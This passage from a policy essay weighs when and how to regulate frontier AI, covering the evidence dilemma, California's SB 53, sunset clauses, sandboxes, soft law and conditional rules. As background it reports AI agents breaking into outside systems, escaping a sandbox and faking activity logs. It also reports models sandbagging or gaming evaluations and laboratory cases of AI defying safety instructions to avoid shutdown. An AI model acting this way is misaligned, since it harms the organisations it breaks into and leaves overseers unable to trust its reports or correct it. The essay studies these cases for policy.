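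Other optimists were also unmoved. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption of economic dynamism. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in November, Londono (2026) still favoured light-touch regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, though of a kind that "addresses core concerns".

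Ball did change his position, but before the incidents. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, then supported SB 53 in 2025 because the new reasoning models had impressed him. He still told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a poor arrangement, and in an interview with Wiblin he said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". In 2026 he proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, which would avoid setting rules for particular models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he is now building a policy team at OpenAI, so he has a professional interest in which rules Congress chooses.

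Politicians moved further than the writers did. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, though not necessarily soon. Trump rejected a slowdown that month but told reporters "we can put guardrails". Public opinion gave politicians a reason to act. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The incidents can't explain all of the change in Congress, because Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June, more than a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face.

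## How do pessimists about AI risk argue for acting early?

Pessimists about AI risk think some harms may be sudden, very large or irreversible. They want governments to act before the evidence is complete because they fear that by the time anyone can prove a danger is real, it will be too late to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in AI's capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the danger impossible to contain. A mild example of rapid change is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within about a year.

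Bengio, Clare and colleagues put more weight on the risk of locking in bad rules in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view in July, calling the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The two groups are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

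Evidence can come too late in two ways. The technology "may already have moved on" by the time policymakers have reliable data, according to a UN News explainer (2026), and they would then write an outdated rule, which they could later amend. Pessimists worry more about the possibility the panel describes, that it might be "too late" to make the decision at all. The panel recommends no policy, but when UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched its report, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

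### What is new since Collingridge?

In Collingridge's dilemma, evidence and entrenchment both build up as a technology spreads, usually over years. In the evidence dilemma, a new model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. The harm could then come too quickly to control, even though the technology was not yet entrenched.

The case for acting early depends on how fast capabilities grow. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. If progress is slow, regulators face much the same dilemma that Collingridge described. If time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) keep growing tenfold a year, then by the time a year-long safety study is finished, the newest models will have time horizons ten times as long as those of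 the models it studied.

Testing may also become less informative as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UN panel adds that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own or because someone had told it to. A government that waits for more test results may therefore learn little from them.

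### If the first serious error is permanent

People usually make technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers investigated exploding boilers and then built better ones. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this method will fail for AI systems much more capable than humans. Their argument rests on four premises:

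- Developers will eventually build an AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried.
- Training changes how a system behaves but does not give developers reliable control over the goals it ends up with.
- Tests on weaker systems can't show what a system will do once it is able to win.
- If it does win, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch. If all four premises are true, it makes no sense to wait for a disaster to show which rules are needed. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds such a system with current methods, so they want a worldwide halt.

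The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a more cautious version of the argument. It notes that experts disagree more about the probability of losing control of AI than about many other risks. But if the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a great deal of advance work on technical problems and on governments' ability to test and oversee AI. Governments would have to start early because this work takes a long time. They would also have to weigh the burden of preparing for something that might never happen.

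A common objection is that nobody could prove such warnings wrong. If a model misbehaves, pessimists can call it an early sign of disaster, and if it behaves well, they can say it isn't yet powerful enough to misbehave. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a related objection from Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, which calls estimates of the risk from human-level AI meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

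The objection is strong against only some of the premises. Researchers can test whether training gives developers reliable control, and the United Nations panel reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Evidence could also count against the pessimists. The panel describes attempts to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. If such a method worked reliably on the most capable models, developers would have much less reason to fear hidden goals. But nobody can safely test whether an AI system could overpower humanity, or whether people could recover afterwards.

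The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the matter either, because both sides can explain them. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done and tightened its safeguards, which looks like successful trial and error. But pessimists can reply that those agents were far too weak to stop anyone from correcting them.

A long record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been about 69 per cent. But the engineers who warned against the tenth launch had a specific reason for concern, because they had seen damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights. A warning that identifies the likely cause of failure deserves more weight than a warning that failure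 is possible.

### How much proof should a law need?

Casper and colleagues argue for early action on different grounds, which don't require any error to be permanent. They think a legislature that demands a high standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Researchers can measure whether a chatbot insults a group of people more easily than whether it subtly associates them with certain jobs. They also find it easier to study harms that have already happened than new ones. Technology companies fund or employ many researchers, too.

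Companies also decide how much to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, according to Casper and colleagues. If companies expect regulators to act only on strong evidence, they have little reason to produce that evidence.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have exploited demands for proof before, over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They compare testimony to Congress in 1965, which opposed action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", with a 2024 letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The resemblance shows that such language can be misused, but not that Lofgren was wrong, since people also ask for evidence because they want to know the answer. Leaded petrol is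 a better example of the danger, because for forty years the industry paid for the research that was supposed to reveal the harm.

On the other side, Bommasani, Li, Narayanan and fourteen others wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should respond only to risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues reply that any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so this condition might never be met.

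They also criticise the 2024 article for setting vague milestones, such as a classification of AI risks. A classification already existed, so it was unclear what would count as completing the task. They complain too that five of the seventeen authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were unlisted, but did not name them. Readers should have known about these interests, but the interests don't make the article's argument wrong.

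The two camps have since moved closer together. In Bommasani, Arora and colleagues' *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), many of the same people argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it. They write that policymakers should look for ways to get evidence faster where experts disagree about a risk. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers can help scientists reach a consensus, including about what they don't know. Casper and colleagues similarly think the first aim of regulation should be to find and study risks. They list fifteen ways to do this, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection.

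California tried this approach. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise the state. All three co-wrote the 2025 paper and wanted policy to follow the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, quotes the evidence dilemma, and its recommendations influenced SB 53, a law intended to collect evidence.

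They still disagree about rules that restrict what companies may do. A legislature can reasonably require much stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty. Similarly, a criminal court requires strong proof because wrongly imprisoning someone is worse than wrongly freeing them, while a civil court usually needs only to find a claim more likely true than false. In the worked example, acting early was the better choice whenever the chance of harm was above 40 per cent, however hard it was to pass or repeal a rule. A legislature that insisted on 95 per cent certainty would wait too long whenever the chance was between 40 and 95 per cent.

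A lower standard would also produce more false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little damage because OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas a mistaken statute might have lasted for years. The historical record suggests that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but nobody knows the true rate. Companies can also exploit a low standard by exaggerating a danger to win rules that burden their competitors.

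### Who learns from waiting?

The worked example assumed that everyone would learn at the same time whether the technology was harmful. In AI, developers have the models, the records of what they did and the results of internal tests. The UN panel notes that although the law requires some disclosure, government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. If only the companies learn from waiting, it has little value to legislators. The companies can use what they learn to improve their products or lobby.

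OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows how far a government can fall behind. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents that ministers released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get private data from one government body, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

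| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had the records but had not documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but the government did not |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message until the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating to give a detailed account.

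Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted to Australian lawmakers that the company had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

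For most of the 92 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach. A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of finding it would have alerted Services Australia around 15 August instead of 10 September. Shortening the first eight weeks would have required a law making OpenAI monitor its agents more closely. Neither duty would help much if a government were slow to read its email. The case supports early disclosure rules, but also shows that companies can be badly informed about their own systems.

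METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can know more than it tells the public. METR studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

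Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close to two the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

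An official who waits for evidence from released products may miss an acceleration that the company can already see in its unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. Including recent internal models raises one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Pessimists should take Anthropic's reason for secrecy seriously, because publishing the details could speed up the research they fear. The company could instead show them to officials in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would legally compel it to hand over documents and would not require a new law. But a subpoena is useful only if legislators know there is something to ask about, and in July nobody in the Australian government had any reason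 to ask OpenAI about Medicare.

### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

The arguments about proof and information don't depend on a risk of catastrophe, since they apply equally to fraud, discrimination or stolen data. The argument from irreversible error does, but how likely the catastrophe has to be depends on what the government wants to do about it.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion. A law on testing and reporting that costs $20 billion in total is worth passing if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. A ban on developing more capable AI that costs $2 trillion in lost benefits is worth passing only if it lowers the chance by more than 20 points. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could support the testing law but not the ban, even if the ban removed the risk entirely.

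Human extinction would be far worse than a loss of $10 trillion, and some people conclude that even a tiny chance of it justifies almost any precaution. But a precaution can also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe. For instance, a ban might delay a treatment needed in a terrible pandemic. When the probabilities on both sides are very small and uncertain, multiplying them by an enormous loss gives little guidance. Drastic measures therefore need evidence that the danger is substantial and that they would reduce it.

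Strict rules can also concentrate power. If a government licensed only a few companies to train frontier AI, fewer people could cause a disaster by mistake. But those companies and the officials who chose them would gain great influence over a technology that many others depend on. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could "enable authoritarian capture". AI could become concentrated without regulation too, since the private sector already produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. An authoritarian government with the best AI might be very hard to remove, so pessimists who worry about irreversible mistakes have to consider whether their own proposals could lead to one.

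An early law that works badly can also make a better one harder to pass. Thierer already uses Europe's experience to argue against new rules in the United States. Car safety is an older example. To meet a federal standard, American carmakers fitted most 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Seat belts save lives, but drivers hated the device, and in October 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it. Congress also gave itself a veto over future standards that relied on anything other than seat belts, such as airbags. Pessimists have particular reason to avoid a similar backlash, because if they are right about the danger, they will need voters to accept much stricter AI rules later.

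## Can rules be designed so that their timing matters less?

Lawmakers who fear acting too early can write a rule that is easy to correct, or "corrigible" in Collingridge's sense. If they fear acting too late, they can start gathering evidence now or give officials powers to hold in reserve. Several kinds of rule are meant to address one or both concerns. The first American law of this kind for frontier AI had its first real test in 2026.

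### Rules that produce information

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining whether and how they manage catastrophic risks (those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). The law sets no standard for these frameworks, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the deadlines as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

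*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials check what the companies say. This eases the information problem, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the reporting duty will have caused only some unnecessary paperwork.

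In the worked example, if nobody would otherwise study the technology, the legislature's cheapest option is to regulate at once and keep the rule, at a cost of $20 billion. If a reporting law were certain to reveal the truth after one period, and the legislature could certainly act on it, waiting would cost $15 billion. The reporting law would then save $5 billion, minus its own cost, without directly preventing any harm. But if the law had less than a 29 per cent chance of revealing the truth, regulating at once would still be cheaper.

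SB 53's reporting requirement did not cover the most important incident of the law's first year. In August a state official told legislators that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained in July why the break-in might not qualify. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

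An official usually can't tell whether an incident meets all these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. For instance, METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs came out in late August, after the hearing. Lawmakers had faced a version of the information problem in 2025, when they had to guess which events would be worth knowing about. They didn't anticipate a break-in that injured nobody during a cybersecurity test.

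The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose the incident, so OpenAI could limit what outsiders examined. Mission Local reports that the investigators OpenAI let in could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't say what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. SB 53's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. In January, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) had criticized the law for providing only "disclosure of intentions".

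New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define incidents exactly as California does, so a similar break-in might fall outside all three laws. New York does have one advantage, a new office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could clarify what counts as deception, for example, without waiting for the legislature, though it couldn't override the statute.

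California has begun to correct its law, but the process will take time. OpenAI itself asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these changes need legislation, and Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-in.

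### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the main case for such clauses in "Temporary Legislation" (2007). A temporary law lets legislators decide in stages, using what they learned from the first stage in the second, rather than deciding once, when they know least. Gersen thought this especially useful for new risks and after a crisis, when fear may lead legislators to overreact. A sunset clause also gives interest groups a new reason to lobby each time the law comes up for renewal.

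Sunset clauses reduce rule lock-in because a rule expires if the legislature does nothing. But a divided legislature may then let a useful law lapse. In the worked example, acting now costs 13 + 7r, where r is the chance that a needless rule stays. If the rule instead expires after the first period unless renewed, let t be the chance that the legislature renews a needless rule, and s the chance that it fails to renew one that turned out to be needed.

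Cost of acting now with an expiry date = 13 + 7t + 9s

Suppose a sunset clause cuts the chance that a needless rule survives from 50 to 20 per cent. The clause is then worth having only if the chance of losing a needed rule is below about 23 per cent. Renewing a rule is hard for the same reason as repealing one, because both can be vetoed, so a sunset clause is riskiest in a legislature that struggles to pass anything.

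Both kinds of error have occurred. Congress eventually made the pause on internet access taxes permanent, along with most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers. But three Patriot Act powers that were still temporary lapsed in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on changes. Texas has put expiry dates on its state agencies since 1977. Most survive their reviews, though the legislature has abolished several dozen.

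Legislators also learn more about some laws than others by the expiry date. Congress created an independent prosecutor for senior officials in 1978, renewed the law three times, and let it expire in 1999 after the long investigation of President Clinton had turned both parties against it. Congress had much less evidence about the federal ban on assault weapons, which passed in 1994 and expired after ten years. A 2004 report to the Justice Department's research arm said it was premature to judge the ban's effect on gun crime, partly because so many older weapons were still in circulation. An AI law with a sunset clause would therefore need someone to collect evidence from the first day, and an expiry date late enough for that evidence to exist.

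### Thresholds that an agency can change

Legislators can let an agency update the part of a law most likely to go out of date, instead of letting the whole law expire. The main example in AI is the EU's training-compute threshold, which the Commission can update but had not changed by July 2026.

Even a prompt decision would take a while to become law. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, they could double between one and two times over the full six months.

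SB 53 gives officials less power, because the California Department of Technology may only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls this a lack of "updateability". The advocacy group observes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it could plausibly adopt a recommendation. Congress passes far fewer, so the same arrangement in a federal law might leave an old definition in place for a decade.

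An automatic formula could update a threshold without requiring a new decision each time. For instance, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest known training run, and officials could publish the resulting number each January. The threshold would rise with the size of training runs, but it could still miss reasoning models, because the formula can't switch to another measure when training computation stops tracking danger. An agency that can change only the number has the same limitation.

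### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised tests that the AI Act provides for, often relax some rules for participating companies. (They are legal arrangements, unlike the isolated computing environment, also called a sandbox, that OpenAI's agents escaped.) Regulatory sandboxes ease both sides of the dilemma on a small scale, because officials see the product in use while few people depend on it.

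Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. Of the 24 firms it accepted into the first group, 18 tested a product. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that joining increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 per cent over the next two years. This suggests that sandboxes help small firms, perhaps because investors trust a firm that a regulator has looked at. It provides little evidence about whether the regulator wrote better rules or customers were safer.

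Utah, whose 1995 digital signature law aged so badly, is a better example of learning. In 2024 the state set up an AI office with a "learning laboratory", which studied mental health chatbots early on. The next year the legislature passed a law covering only those chatbots, which requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what their makers can do with users' data.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, and LexisNexis lists sandboxes among the Commission's priorities for 2026. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is not fined but remains liable for harm to others. But companies choose whether to apply, so officials may see mostly the careful ones. A sandbox for products on their way to market would also have missed the break-ins of 2026, which involved models that companies were still developing or testing.

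### Soft law

In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant argues that soft law, which courts can't enforce directly, is the least bad option for AI. He says officials or industry groups can write it quickly, try it out, and drop what fails, and it can easily apply across borders. Marchant recalls people insisting around 2006 that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

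Compliance is the weak point. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. In a 2025 study of the promises that 16 AI companies made to the White House, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for securing model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they didn't describe, but outsiders couldn't have known that from the disclosures.

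Voluntary programmes work better when someone can punish a breach indirectly. Leading journals won't publish stem-cell research unless the scientists followed agreed standards, so scientists follow them. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and a court can treat a well-established code as evidence of what a careful company does. Marchant concedes that AI is a hard case, because companies would lose profit by following some guidelines, such as those against manipulating users.

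The EU pairs a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models with a binding law, the AI Act. A company that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025, still have to meet those duties. Officials can revise the code faster than the Act.

### Conditional rules

A conditional rule passes now but takes effect only when a stated capability, incident or measurement occurs. The idea became popular in AI through companies' own safety policies. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described it as a commitment that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon,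 its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model's weights from theft.

Such a commitment needs a clearly described capability, tests that detect it early, protections that match it, and someone to check that the company does what it promised. People who disagree about the future can still agree on the commitment. Someone who expects no dangerous model before 2040 can accept a demanding duty that applies only to dangerous models, because they don't expect it to take effect soon. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try these commitments voluntarily and that governments could later turn the ones that worked into law.

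Leicht thinks conditional laws look elegant "on a whiteboard" but work very badly in practice, because their conditions are hard to measure and legislators have little political reason to pass them. If the condition is vague, such as a finding by a panel of experts, companies can't tell when the rule will apply. If it is specific, such as a score on a test, developers can train a model for the test or, worse, make it do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Legislators also want to show voters that they have dealt with a worry, and a law that does nothing for years, and may never do anything, earns them little credit. Leicht thinks the political problem matters less for obscure subjects, where legislators care mainly about results, but AI is no longer obscure.

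Conditional rules work where an independent body already measures the condition that triggers them. Since 1970, American unemployment insurance has paid extra weeks of benefits in states where unemployment passes set levels, and no worker or employer can do much to change the figure. AI has no comparable statistic. Even for a single company's models, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research had already been crossed.

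#### A sample rule

A conditional rule for dangerous hacking ability might read as follows.

1. Every three months, a large frontier developer must let evaluators appointed by the state test its most capable model, including unreleased models.
2. The duty in paragraph 3 applies to the developer for two years if the model breaks into at least three of ten replica company networks that the developer has not seen, or if any of its AI systems enters an outside organisation's computers without permission.
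3. The developer may run models at least as capable as the one that met the condition only in an environment that an independent team has tried and failed to break out of.

The first problem is measurement. A developer has no reason to train its model for this test, because a higher score brings the duty sooner, and there is a real danger of sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability. A model that can break into half of such networks has about a 95 per cent chance of breaking into at least three out of ten. If it sandbags and succeeds only a tenth of the time, that chance falls to 7 per cent, and even four tests a year would have only about a one-in-four chance of catching it. Evaluators would need the right to see the developer's own results and to retrain a copy of the model so that it performs as well as it can.

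The incident condition is a backstop that doesn't depend on a test score, and the victim can report the break-in. In 2026 it would have applied to OpenAI by 21 July, when the company said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't notice the June breach of the Medicare portal until August, so the condition works only as well as the monitoring behind it. It would also come too late if the first serious incident were irreversible, so the rule depends entirely on the test to guard against that.

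The rule does better against the political objection. Testing would begin at once, so its sponsors would have something to show voters. Legislators can also win credit for laws that do nothing yet. By June 2022, thirteen American states had passed laws that would ban most abortions if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Leicht could fairly reply that supporters of those laws wanted the condition to be met, whereas voters who fear dangerous AI hope the condition for this rule never is. Still, a promise to contain any company whose AI breaks into someone else's computers would have been easier to explain in the autumn of 2026 than in July 2025, when Leicht was writing.

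Postponing a duty doesn't always overcome opposition to it. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly (2025) explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not require audits. A duty triggered by a condition might meet less opposition than one triggered by a date, because a company that sincerely thinks the danger is remote doesn't expect the condition to be met, whereas it knows that a 2030 duty will take effect.

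### Who should have the power to adjust?

Most of these designs need someone outside the legislature to revise a threshold, run a test or decide whether a condition has been met. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that acting early creates this need. A government that can't safely wait for better knowledge must impose controls without knowing exactly which ones it wants, and will probably impose too many. It must then be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as it learns. Legislatures are too slow for this, so Parson would delegate more power to technically competent bodies, including some of the power, normally held by legislators, to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover.

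Parson acknowledges that power would move from elected representatives to experts, that companies would need a way to challenge decisions based on weak evidence, and that voters would find it harder to hold anyone responsible. He considers the shift modest, and preferable both to regulation that doesn't work and to the broad bans that some people propose.

Such powers could become large. California's November recommendations would let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. A legislature might reasonably want officials to be able to shut down a model overnight, but a cap on a whole line of research could decide which companies survive, and an official who set it wrongly might never face an election.

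When a legislature delegates power, how easily it can take that power back matters as much as how much it delegates. In the EU, either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The AI Act grants that power for five years at a time, renewed automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. In the United States, since *INS v. Chadha*, Congress must normally overrule an agency by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Delegation is therefore harder to correct in the United States, which is a reason for Congress to put an expiry date on the powers it delegates.

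American courts have also made delegation harder to use. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Congress can still grant an agency discretion, but it has to do so clearly. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of AI might spend years in court.

Delegated power is also of little use without staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Adjusting a rule well requires people who understand the newest models, and the companies that build those models are competing to hire them.

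### Do flexible rules favour the industry?

Each time officials revise a rule, companies get another chance to influence it. The public pays attention when a legislature passes a law, but few people follow a consultation on how to count training compute. The companies that will have to comply follow it closely. Over several revisions, small concessions could turn a strict rule into a mild one without anyone publicly deciding to weaken it.

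This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because so few people have the relevant expertise. Singer and colleagues wrote their guide to implementing SB 53 with contributors and advisers from universities and think tanks. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that the advice was biased. But when a regulator wants independent experts, most of them may have worked, or may soon work, for the companies it regulates.

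Fixed statutes are also subject to lobbying. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed. The useful comparison is therefore between lobbying that happens once in public and lobbying that never stops. So far, revisions and proposals have both loosened and tightened rules. The EU's Omnibus mostly relaxed the AI Act but added a ban on nudification systems. After the break-ins, California's officials recommended stricter rules and OpenAI supported strengthening the law. It is unknown whether this mix would continue through several quiet years. An agency could make drift easier to spot by publishing its reasons for each change and any advice it rejected from its own experts.

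### Can companies plan around rules that change?

Companies also complain when rules are too flexible. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bertuzzi sees the EU's compute threshold as a test of whether adaptable rules can also be predictable.

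Loosely worded rules tend to gain detail later. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to define who is responsible for managing serious risks, but lets them choose how. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of what this commitment means, with a detailed checklist. Companies may welcome the guidance, but a cautious lawyer will advise them to follow every item, and the flexible commitment will then work much like a fixed rule.

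Late changes can also reward companies that put off preparing. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had gambled on a delay had saved it. If this happens repeatedly, companies will learn to wait until the last moment, and hardly any may be ready for a deadline that officials mean to keep.

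A legislature can limit this damage by setting in advance how a rule may change. It could let an agency move a threshold only once a year, within a stated range and with six months' notice, and allow immediate changes only in emergencies, which the agency must justify afterwards. A developer planning a training run would then know the strictest threshold it might face, even if not the exact one. But six months is a long time when capabilities double every few months, and shorter notice would make the rule more accurate but harder to plan for. A range chosen today could also prove wrong.

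## Can AI development be slowed to the speed of lawmaking?

If law can't keep up with a technology, governments could try to slow the technology down. Marchant considered this in 2011 and, based on history, thought it was highly unlikely to work. In 2026 the idea gained support from the companies that build AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in late November. Supporters call the idea "pacing". Most want to slow the growth in what the most capable models can do, which would leave people free to keep using existing models.

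### How Dario Amodei changed his position

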